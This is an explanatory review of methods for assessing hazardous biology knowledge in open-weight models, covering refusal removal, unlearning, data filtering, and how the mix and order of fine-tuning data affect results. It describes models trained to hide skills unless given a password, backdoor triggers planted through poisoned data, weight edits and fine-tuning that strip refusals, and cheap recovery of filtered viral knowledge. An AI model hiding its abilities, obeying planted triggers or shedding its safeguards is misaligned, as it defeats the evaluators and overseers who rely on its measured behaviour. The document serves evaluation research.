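Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on biology tests. It did not include a fine-tuned version of Beam, but the released model's results still show how much refusals could be lowering its score. On World-Class Biology, Beam had a raw score of 37.9% and refused 4.9% of the time, which gives a refusal-corrected score of 39.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, removing refusals could raise the raw score to 42.8% at most. The leading model, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%, so Beam could not catch up without more skill.

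On three other tests, Reflection AI didn't record refusals separately and counted any response without the right answer as wrong. Beam came first on one of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61%. That score doesn't show how many of the remaining 39% were refusals.

Refusals could matter much more on openly dangerous requests. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with ten using a pre-launch version of Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. However, nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

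Reflection AI interprets this result as a slight safety advantage for Beam, but acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant. It doesn't report how often either model refused the participants. Even if the difference were real, Beam might have scored lower because it refused more often or because it knew less. Only the lack of knowledge would still offer protection after someone removed the refusals.

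## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A model with its refusals removed might score 40% on a multiple-choice test about piano tuning, then 50% after an assessor trains it on piano manuals. The manuals may have taught the model some of the answers, but the gain alone doesn't prove that they taught it anything.

The model may have learned about tuning in pretraining but not shown it until it was trained on the manuals. This is recovered knowledge, and someone misusing the model could probably elicit it without the manuals. The model may instead have become better at taking this kind of test, or learned clues to the right option, such as the right answer often being the longest. Points gained in those ways don't make a model more dangerous.

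Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means for a model to have lost a fact completely. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that it began in 1949 instead, and that every training text gave that date. If the model has truly lost the fact, its weights would be the same in that imagined world, apart from the randomness of training. With W for the weights and Y for the right answer, the condition is

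I(W; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can retrain a model on a different history for every fact, so researchers use indirect tests.

### Models with a known gap

Assessors rarely know what a model learned in pretraining, so they can't verify their conclusions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents containing knowledge related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of documents. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens.

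The researchers also applied "circuit breaking", a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. The resulting models had learned the biology and then lost access to it. Before any tampering, they scored about as low as the filtered models, so the scores didn't show which models lacked the knowledge and which had it but failed to use it.

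The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score well above chance on it without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the answer options, and they still scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right, almost a third of the test.

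| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Even on the other 868 questions, the filtered models beat random guessing by about 9 points. In a second version of the test, the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to each answer without listing the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, so some of their remaining points on the multiple-choice version probably came from comparing the options.

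To test whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on almost 100,000 such questions from other subjects. Each model gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10. Practice with the format could therefore explain only a small gain in these models, which had already seen many exam-style questions in pretraining. A model with less practice might gain more.

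The researchers then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The models with suppressed knowledge recovered it quickly, while the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training.

The filtered models are resistant only in the sense that they learn the subject slowly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovering the lost performance took 10,000 training steps. It estimates that the computing would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. Even so, the filtered models needed a large amount of domain text, as one would expect if they had to learn the subject from it.

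A filtered model could still use the missing information when given it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A test that lets the model use a browser may therefore show little of the gap in its knowledge.

Filtering was also much less effective at limiting a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests than at limiting its knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models from another team to comply with such requests. The one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content resisted only slightly better than the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can try to comply without knowing anything precise. Their main models had no instruction training, so the study can't show how compliance data and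 domain data work together.

### Training on neutral text

An assessor can train the refusal-removed piano model on neutral text that matches the manuals in amount and format. If this raises the score from 40% to 48%, most of the 10-point gain didn't require the manuals. The model probably had the knowledge already, or it needed practice with the format or more training to repair damage from refusal removal. If the score stays at 40%, the gain depended on something specific to the manuals.

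O'Brien and colleagues ran this test with Wikipedia text. Their suppressed models soon began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods of "unlearning", which are meant to make a model forget a subject. They similarly found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance.

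A rise in score after training on neutral text is fairly good evidence that the manuals weren't necessary, provided the neutral text contains nothing about pianos. If the text is an encyclopedia, the assessor should first remove its articles about them.

If fine-tuning on neutral text changes nothing, that is weaker evidence, because neutral text may fail to bring out knowledge the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning these models on a subject where they weren't hiding anything did little to restore the hidden skill. An assessor who relied on that result would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the skill.

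### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that give little help in guessing one another, such as the years of different historical events. If a model improves on the facts left out of retraining, it must therefore have kept some of them through unlearning.

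They used mostly Llama 3 8B and three kinds of factual question: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each set had five groups of 157 questions. The researchers retrained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the procedure with a different group held out. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

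The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with multiple-choice questions raises both models' accuracy and its effect largely cancels out. The three unlearning methods lowered the probability of the facts, scrambled the model's internal activations, or trained it on wrong answers. When the models kept their other abilities, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods, which means most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

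A recovery rate should also be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. If the original model answers 80% of questions correctly, a model that guesses at random among four options still has a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 80, or about 31%.

The researchers checked their assumption with random birthdays for invented people, because no birthday can be worked out from the others. A model with no earlier training on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was the best result from several settings, and each accuracy had a margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

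An assessor can use the same idea by leaving some of the tested facts out of the domain data. For example, the piano manuals might contain the answers to only half of the test questions.

| Questions | Before the manuals | After the manuals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the manuals | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
| Facts left out | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| All questions | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

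The model gained 6 points on facts the manuals never mentioned, so those points came from recovered knowledge, format or clues. It gained 8 points more than that on the facts the manuals covered, and this difference is the best estimate of what the manuals taught. Half the questions test covered facts, so the difference accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained on the whole test.

This split can overstate either recovery or teaching. If a passage about string tension helps the model work out an answer that the assessor left out, some of the 6 points counted as recovery come from teaching. Some of the 8 points counted as teaching may be recovery if the model already knew a fact but reveals it only after training on that fact. Deeb and Roger say their method could miss knowledge that a model hides separately for each fact, for example in different layers.

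The researchers tried to create a difficult case of this kind. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep giving the others. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the rest. After the model was retrained on some of the hidden birthdays, it got 83% of the other hidden birthdays right. The method therefore works even when the hiding is fairly selective, although the researchers aren't sure how well this carries over to more natural cases.

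The method doesn't suit practical skills. Programming, for example, is hard to divide into parts where practising one doesn't improve the others, and Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover skills of this kind. Much of cybersecurity has the same problem.

### Training on false domain text

The assessor could also rewrite the piano manuals so that they keep the vocabulary and style but give the wrong facts. If the model improves after training on the false manuals, it can't have learned the right answers from them. Equal gains from the true and false manuals would suggest that the true facts added nothing. If only the true manuals help, it becomes more likely that the model learned the facts from them.

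O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology texts for a different purpose, hoping that learning false information would make the filtered models even harder to retrain. They had a language model rewrite biology papers in two ways, one with subtle errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes. They then mixed the false texts into the last stage of pretraining.

The false texts slightly slowed later domain training on multiple-choice questions. But they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attentive to biological concepts and so better able to use clues in the questions. An assessor who saw a similar rise after training a filtered model on the true papers might easily have attributed it to the facts in those papers.

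Greenblatt and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in models that had hidden skills and had learned to imitate a weak model. Training these models on the weak model's poor answers still raised accuracy slightly on two of four tasks. The models already had the skills, so bad examples may sometimes bring out good answers.

The false-text test can overstate how much the true text taught, because the model may learn the false facts. Suppose the false piano manuals raise the score from 40% to 46% and the true ones raise it to 50%. If the false manuals also taught the model wrong answers to 3% of the questions, which it would otherwise have answered correctly, the score without those errors would have been 49%. The true facts would then have added only 1 point, rather than the 4 points between the two measured scores.

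Using false manuals can also lead the assessor to underestimate how much the model was newly taught if some true statements survive the rewriting. A specialist should check the false manuals against the test questions before the assessor uses the manuals.

### Stand-in experiments

All these tests rely on assumptions about how models store and hide knowledge. A stand-in experiment checks those assumptions on a harmless subject, where the experimenter controls which facts the model lacks and which questions it refuses. For example, an experimenter could invent 200 facts about a fictional piano maker, teach a model 100 of them, and train it to refuse all questions about the company. Compliance data should then restore up to 100 correct answers, and a catalogue containing all 200 facts should teach the other 100. If the assessor's method attributes 150 correct answers to the catalogue, it is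 counting 50 recovered facts as newly taught.

Greenblatt and colleagues ran the recovery half of such an experiment. Their password-locked models performed well when the prompt contained the password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers could measure each model's full ability by testing it with the password, and then measure how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without the password.

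On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. When both mathematics and programming skills were hidden, training on either could restore the other. A few mathematics solutions could not teach a model to program, so this kind of gain is strong evidence that training recovered knowledge the model already had.

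How much ability the locked models recovered depended on the quality of the examples. Locked models trained on examples from a moderately good model that made many mistakes ended up better than that model but well below their own full ability. An assessor using mediocre domain data could recover part of a model's knowledge, switch to better data, and mistake the rest of the recovery for newly taught knowledge.

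Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance in code writing and code explanation. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. A model may therefore still have the knowledge even if reinforcement learning on practice questions fails to recover it.

The speed of improvement during fine-tuning is not a reliable way to tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. Quick gains may suggest recovery and slow gains may suggest teaching, but Deeb and Roger argue that no one knows how many training steps or examples separate the two. A developer can also deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, and its hidden knowledge would then look like missing knowledge.

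Stand-ins can also make recovery look easier or harder than it is. In a small test with models trained from scratch, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock a skill the model had hidden throughout its training as one it had learned to hide later. When Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on random birthdays learned in fine-tuning, two of their three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. They think fine-tuned knowledge may be more superficial and so easier to erase. Facts about a fictional piano maker could therefore be a poor substitute for knowledge learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

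### How fast missing knowledge returns

Models of proteins and DNA provide more evidence on how quickly a model can learn what its developers left out. They predict biological sequences much as a language model predicts text, but they don't hold conversations and so don't refuse requests. Training can change only their skill, so better results can't be due to fewer refusals. For the same reason, these models can't be used to study the effect of refusal removal.

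Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others without any from viruses. They tested how well the models could fill in missing parts of protein sequences, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

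Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance in filling in sequences and predicting mutations. The researchers didn't report recovery on the third task. Computing cost the most for the model with 3 billion parameters, at between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size because larger models had lost more relative to their unfiltered versions. In this study, each filtered model had an unfiltered version, so the researchers knew exactly how much performance it had to recover.

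They also trained the largest models to predict mutations using measurements from non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's average correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 would be a perfect match. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, although the filtered model still hadn't been trained on any viral proteins. Some of its improvement at the general task had carried over to viruses.

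A gain after training on neighbouring material isn't always recovered knowledge. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and it finished 0.091 ahead of the filtered model. Someone who retrained only the filtered model would have thought that most of the gap had closed.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval tests and applied them to Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Evo 2's developers had excluded data on viruses that infect humans from its training. In a summary of the study, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that fine-tuning the model on related viruses quickly improved its predictions for the excluded ones. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the excluded sequences about as well as some harmless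 sequences from its original training.

The researchers also used "probing", which meant training a simple predictor on the model's internal activations without changing the model. This predictor estimated the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. This suggests that Evo 2 already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses, perhaps because they share features with organisms in its training data.

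That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the unfiltered model belonged to the ESM-2 family rather than Evo 2, and Maiwald and colleagues describe ESM-2 models as relatively poor at predicting mutations in viral proteins. A filtered Evo 2 model could match it even if filtering had removed some knowledge. The skill was also slight. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.2, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse.

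Evo 2 regained its skill quickly and the models in *Deep Ignorance* regained theirs slowly, but these results don't necessarily conflict. A DNA model can apply patterns from one virus to a related one, while a language model can't work out an arbitrary fact from another. The tests also measured different things. How long a model takes to regain a skill depends on how much of it the model can infer from what it already knows, so an assessor can't draw a general rule from either result.

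### When separation fails

If the model refuses the hardest questions, an assessor may be unable to tell whether domain data taught it anything. The clock-repair model in the earlier example attempted 60 questions, got 42 right, and refused the other 40. Suppose training on clock manuals also removes its refusals, and it then gets 60 of the 100 right. If the refused questions were as easy as the others, the model would have scored 70 before training had it answered them all, so the manuals appear to have made it worse. If they were much harder and it knew only 8 of the 40 answers, it would have scored 50, so the manuals added 10 correct answers. Testing a refusal-removed version can show how many answers the model already knew, but only if that version no longer refuses the hard questions.

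Recovered knowledge is also harder to tell from newly taught knowledge when one dataset changes both the model's willingness to answer and its skill, as the training data in the jailbreak-tax experiments could. Domain data written as questions and answers can do both, since every example trains the model to answer.

Testing on facts that appear in neither dataset helps separate the effect of the taught facts from the rest of the gain, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from willingness to answer and how much from recovered knowledge. To separate those two, the assessor needs to use compliance data with no piano content and check, before training on the manuals begins, that the resulting model attempts every question.

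Even a careful comparison can mislead if a model can score well by exploiting the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues tried altering their filtered models' internal activations to draw out the right answers. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but it didn't work when the models couldn't see the options. The researchers think the models may have learned general tricks for choosing an option. If an assessor's domain data and only test both consist of multiple-choice questions, every training example teaches the facts and the tricks together. Neutral questions in the same format can measure the tricks that work in any subject, but not those that work only on questions in the domain. The assessor would need a second test with written answers to find out whether the model can answer without seeing the options.

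## How the ratio and order of the data affect the result

A four-version comparison treats each kind of data as present or absent, but an assessor who trains a model on both must also decide how much of each to use and which to use first. Two assessors could start with the same model, compliance data and piano manuals and still publish different scores because they chose differently. In experiments on harmless subjects, order alone has changed a score by more than ten points. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how either choice affects a hazard score.

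### What a ratio counts

The mixture ratio is the share of compliance data in the whole training set. It can be measured in examples or in tokens, so "10% compliance data" can describe two different mixtures. If an assessor combines 1,000 compliance examples of 200 tokens each with 9,000 piano texts of 2,000 tokens each, compliance data are 10% of the examples but only about 1.1% of the tokens (200,000 of 18.2 million). To reach 10% of the tokens, the assessor would need 10,000 compliance examples.

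Tokens and examples aren't the only possible units.

| What the assessor counts | Share of compliance data |
|---|---|
| Examples | 10% |
| Tokens | 1.1% |
| Tokens in the loss, if only the 150 answer tokens of each compliance example count | 0.8% |
| Examples shown, if the model sees each compliance example five times and each piano text once | 36% |

The third row reflects a common practice. For instance, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the loss on every token of a document but only on the answers in question-and-answer pairs.

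Training steps are harder to count. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples. With 100 examples to a batch, an assessor who trains on the compliance data separately uses 10 of 100 steps for it. If the assessor shuffles all the data together, almost every step includes some compliance data.

The loss formula can also override the ratio. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained models on harmless tasks and mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples, making safety examples 9% of the total. They paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. In the versions trained on these responses, the loss was the sum of two averages, one over the safety examples and one over the task examples. In any batch with both kinds, the safety examples together therefore carried as much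 weight as all the task examples.

A ratio doesn't describe what the examples contain, even when its unit is clear. *DataShield* (2026) ranks ordinary instruction examples by how strongly they push a model towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before, while the 1,000 highest-ranked generally damaged safety more than examples chosen by rival methods. Both sets came from harmless data. An assessor who replaces one compliance dataset with another at the same ratio may therefore get a different answer rate.

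### Fixed totals and fixed amounts

An assessor can study the ratio by keeping the total amount of data constant and swapping one kind for the other, or by keeping the amount of one kind constant and varying the other. Suppose that 1,000 compliance examples are enough to remove every refusal from the piano model and that adding more has no effect. Suppose also that the model's accuracy starts at 40% and rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 piano texts.

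| Design | Compliance examples | Piano texts | Compliance share of examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 49% |
| Fixed total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Fixed total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 41% |
| Fixed piano texts | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% | 45% |
| Fixed piano texts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Fixed piano texts | 9,000 | 5,000 | 64% | 45% |

When the total amount of training data is fixed, the score falls by 8 points as the share of compliance data rises, because the model has fewer piano texts to learn from. When the piano texts are held fixed instead, raising the compliance share from 17% to 64% doesn't change the score. An assessor who saw only the first result could easily conclude, wrongly, that compliance data damage the model's skill.

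The fixed-total design shows how someone with a limited training budget could best divide it. The fixed-amount design shows how adding compliance data changes a model trained on a given set of manuals, which an assessor needs to know for attribution. It's also closer to the situation of a misuser who already has good domain data, since compliance examples are easy to get and can be added without removing any manuals.

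The fixed-amount design also has a flaw, because the versions in the table train on different numbers of examples, from 6,000 to 14,000. The assessor can bring them all up to 14,000 by adding neutral examples of similar length and format. The version with 1,000 compliance examples would get 8,000 neutral ones, and the version with 5,000 would get 4,000.

Varying the total amount of data at a constant ratio is also useful, because the two kinds of data may stop helping at different points. In the example, the compliance data reach their full effect at 1,000 examples, while more piano texts continue to add skill, so doubling the mixture would improve only the model's accuracy.

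### Mixing mathematics, programming and conversation

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used two of these designs on harmless data. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, programming tasks and general conversations.

With the proportions held constant, the effect of mixing depended on the total amount of data. With 1/256 of the data, models trained on the mixture generally did better at each task than models trained only on that task's data. With all the data, the smallest model did worse at all three tasks when trained on the mixture than when trained on each task's data alone. A ratio that works with one amount of data may therefore not work with another.

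The researchers then varied the amount of mathematics and programming data while holding the conversations constant, and did the reverse. Adding conversations hardly affected performance in mathematics, and adding specialised data hardly affected performance in conversation. They concluded that the amount of data matters more than the ratio.

That conclusion is a little broader than the experiment supports. If the amount of one kind of data stays constant, changing the ratio always changes the amount of the other kind, so the design can't completely separate the effect of ratio from the effect of amount. The experiment does show that a model can learn about as much from a given set of mathematics problems whether they are mixed with few conversations or many.

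Programming was the exception, as its scores fluctuated when the ratio changed. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the conversations, some of which included programming in a different style from the programming data. When they removed the programming and mathematics, leaving about 63,000 of the 86,000 conversations, the abilities interfered with each other less. By this account, the ratio matters most when the two kinds of data overlap. Compliance data could overlap with piano manuals if some examples answer questions about pianos, so an assessor should check for that before assuming that the ratio is unimportant.

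### Small harmful shares in ordinary data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger phrase followed the request. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different numbers of harmful examples, shuffled into between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless ones. How often the trigger worked depended largely on the number of harmful examples, even when their share of the data varied a hundredfold.

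The same researchers found a similar pattern in pretraining, using a trigger that made models produce gibberish. The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The share of trigger examples in each batch also had an effect, so the number of examples wasn't quite the whole explanation. In a further experiment, researchers trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. When they put more trigger examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on such examples, and dense batches use up the examples in fewer steps. If so, it would be useful to report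 steps alongside examples and tokens.

These results don't transfer directly to compliance data. An assessor usually wants the model to answer every request, whereas a hidden trigger must work without changing the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning data in the trigger experiment also included one refusal for every harmful example, and the harmless data were ordinary instructions, not long technical documents.

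*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. Five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters complied with less than 9% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and about 97% after standard fine-tuning on harmful examples alone. The paper also tested mixtures with as little as 1% harmful data, and its summary gives the same figure of about 97% for the whole range. If that figure holds at the low end, diluting the harmful examples did little to protect the models.

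A small share of the data can also make a model safer. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), adding well-chosen safety examples equal to 0.05% of the training data reduced harmful outputs by up to 41%. The researchers chose the examples based on how the response handled the request and how many kinds of harm the examples covered. In the piano mixture, 0.05% would be five examples.

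Five refusals could easily get into a set of 9,000 piano texts by accident, particularly if a language model wrote some of the texts and declined a few requests. The assessor should search the domain data for refusals before training, because even a handful could weaken the effect of the compliance data.

### What the last stage of training can undo

An assessor can train on the compliance data first, on the domain data (here, about pianos) first, or on both together. The choice matters because each training step lowers the loss only on its own batch. If the two datasets are used in separate stages, nothing in the second stage preserves what the model learned in the first, whether that was to answer requests or facts about pianos.

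Suppose that an assessor tries all three arrangements with the same data and gets these results.

| Arrangement | Answer rate | Refusal-corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance data, then piano manuals | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Piano manuals, then compliance data | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Both together | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Two arrangements have the same raw score for different reasons. The model trained on compliance data last answers every question but has lost some of what it learned from the manuals, while the model trained on both together kept that knowledge but still refuses a tenth of the questions. When compliance data comes first, many of the refusals return. If that model scored 40% before training on the manuals, its raw score would be 10 points lower afterward, which would make the manuals look harmful even though its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from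 40% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and real results could rank the arrangements in any order.

Dong and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting in harmless subjects. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below, with mathematics and programming scored as percentages and conversation rated by a judge.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
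| Only the data for that task | 49.1% | 18.4% | 5.88 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5% | 14.6% | 5.76 |
| Programming, then mathematics, then conversation | 31.4% | 15.9% | 5.72 |
| Programming and mathematics mixed, then conversation | 32.6% | 15.2% | 6.02 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the specialised data repeated in the last stage | 41.9% | 17.7% | 6.08 |

Training on conversation data last lowered the smallest model's mathematics score by about 15 points compared with mixing all the data together, and the larger models' scores by 10 to 12 points. Repeating a tiny part of the specialised data in the last stage recovered more than half of the smallest model's loss, which suggests that much of the skill was still there. HumanEval, the programming test, is so small that differences of a few points may be noise. Conversation data came last in every sequence, so the experiment didn't test the reverse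 order.

### Losing refusals during harmless training

A model can also forget refusals. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened them, and Pham and colleagues describe this loss as catastrophic forgetting. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested how the loss depends on the order of the training data. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, summaries of German-language articles, and science questions, in all six possible orders.

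Both models complied with more of the 240 harmful test requests after the last task than before training, whatever order the tasks came in. The size of the increase depended on the order, and much of the variation appeared after the last task.

Part of that variation could be judge error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their classifier mistook clipped answers for harmful ones after training on science questions, and a model is most likely to give clipped answers just after such training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a different classifier, so the error may be smaller or absent in their results. Checking for incoherent answers at each stage would help show whether it occurred.

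Their study also shows how easily an effect of the amount of training can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Their original task-only runs made 936 updates per task, while the runs with safety examples made 1,032, so they added a control with the same batches and number of updates, in which the safety examples had no effect on the loss. An assessor comparing orders needs the same kind of match, or a longer second stage could look like an effect of order.

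In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented medical world, where they controlled everything the models learned. The training texts covered which drugs cause which effects, but the researchers removed every text that went from a harmful effect back to a drug that causes it. They then taught the models to refuse questions asking for such a drug. Harmless fine-tuning weakened these refusals, and the models gave unsafe answers to 43.2% of the questions. The models had inferred the links from effect to drug from texts that went from drug to effect. In an assessment, domain training could similarly weaken a refusal and expose an answer that appears in none of the domain data. The experiment didn't vary the ratio or order of the data.

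### When removed refusals return

Later training can also bring refusals back. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from five open-weight models by editing their weights, then gave the models ordinary further training. About 0.1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples were refusals. The researchers tested each version on the same 100 harmful requests.

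| Model | Original refusal rate | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% |

Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit that removed refusals, even in models that had gone back to refusing most requests, so these models must have been refusing through some other mechanism. An assessor who checked only that the edit was still in the weights would have wrongly concluded that the models no longer refused. Assessors therefore have to measure the answer rate again after every training stage.

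Reinforcement learning from human feedback left the average refusal rate at 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in refusal rates to the training method, because the datasets and settings also differed. They suggest that the supervised data counteracted the edit more strongly because it contained written refusals, whereas the reinforcement learning only gave harmful answers low scores.

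The study is a good reason to measure refusals after domain training, but its results can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular assessment. Glass and colleagues removed refusals with a weight edit, and a model that learned to comply from examples might behave differently. They also used only one share of refusals, and they note that measuring how the share affects the outcome would require varying it.

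Learned behaviours can also fade at different speeds even when no examples contradict them. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues first trained models until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued with ordinary text. The behaviour weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the trigger examples into the earlier training. In one case it dropped faster than in another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Two refusal-removed models with the same answer rate might likewise respond differently to the same piano manuals.

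### Practising questions before reading documents

Jiang and colleagues studied the order of domain data in a setting that doesn't involve refusals. They tested whether a model learns more from documents if it has already practised answering questions about similar ones. They collected Wikipedia articles about 2023, which Llama-2 had mostly not seen in pretraining, and set aside 256 articles on films for testing. The practice set had 1,720 other film articles with questions and answers.

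Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.5% of the test questions correctly. It answered 72.2% correctly when the prompt included the relevant article.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions and articles together, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

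The smaller model scored highest, at 48.1%, when it was trained on practice questions alone before the combined stage. None of these questions were about the test articles, so they can't have taught the model the test answers. The researchers think that training on questions first teaches a model what people are likely to ask, so it stores facts from later documents in a more usable form.

These comparisons change the number of training passes as well as the order. The model went through the practice material three times when it came first, but only once through the questions when they came last, because the researchers found that more passes at the end usually lowered the score. With a single pass, practising first scored 33.3%, only 3 points higher than the usual order.

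A fairer test comes from another part of the study, where each practice question and its article appeared three times. Putting all the appearances of a question before those of its article gave 38.2%, and putting them after gave 27.2%, an 11-point difference due to order alone. When the researchers instead alternated questions and articles over the three passes, the gap shrank to 2.7 points.

The model also forgot earlier training in this experiment. When it learned the practice questions first and then read the matching articles, its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to 30%. Combining the questions and articles in one stage solved the problem, but the researchers couldn't tell which the model was learning first.

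Compliance data also come as requests and answers, so if a model learns more from the piano manuals after compliance training, the benefit may have come from practising answers rather than from losing its refusals. To check, the assessor can train another version with the same amount of harmless questions and answers that the released model would never refuse, placed at the same point in training. If that version gains as much from the manuals, refusal removal wasn't responsible for the benefit.

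### No direct measurement of hazard

No published study appears to vary the ratio or order of compliance data and domain data and then measure hazardous skill, though one may exist. The studies on the share of harmful data measured whether models complied, but not how good their answers were. Dong and Jiang and their colleagues measured skill, but in subjects where the models weren't refusing.

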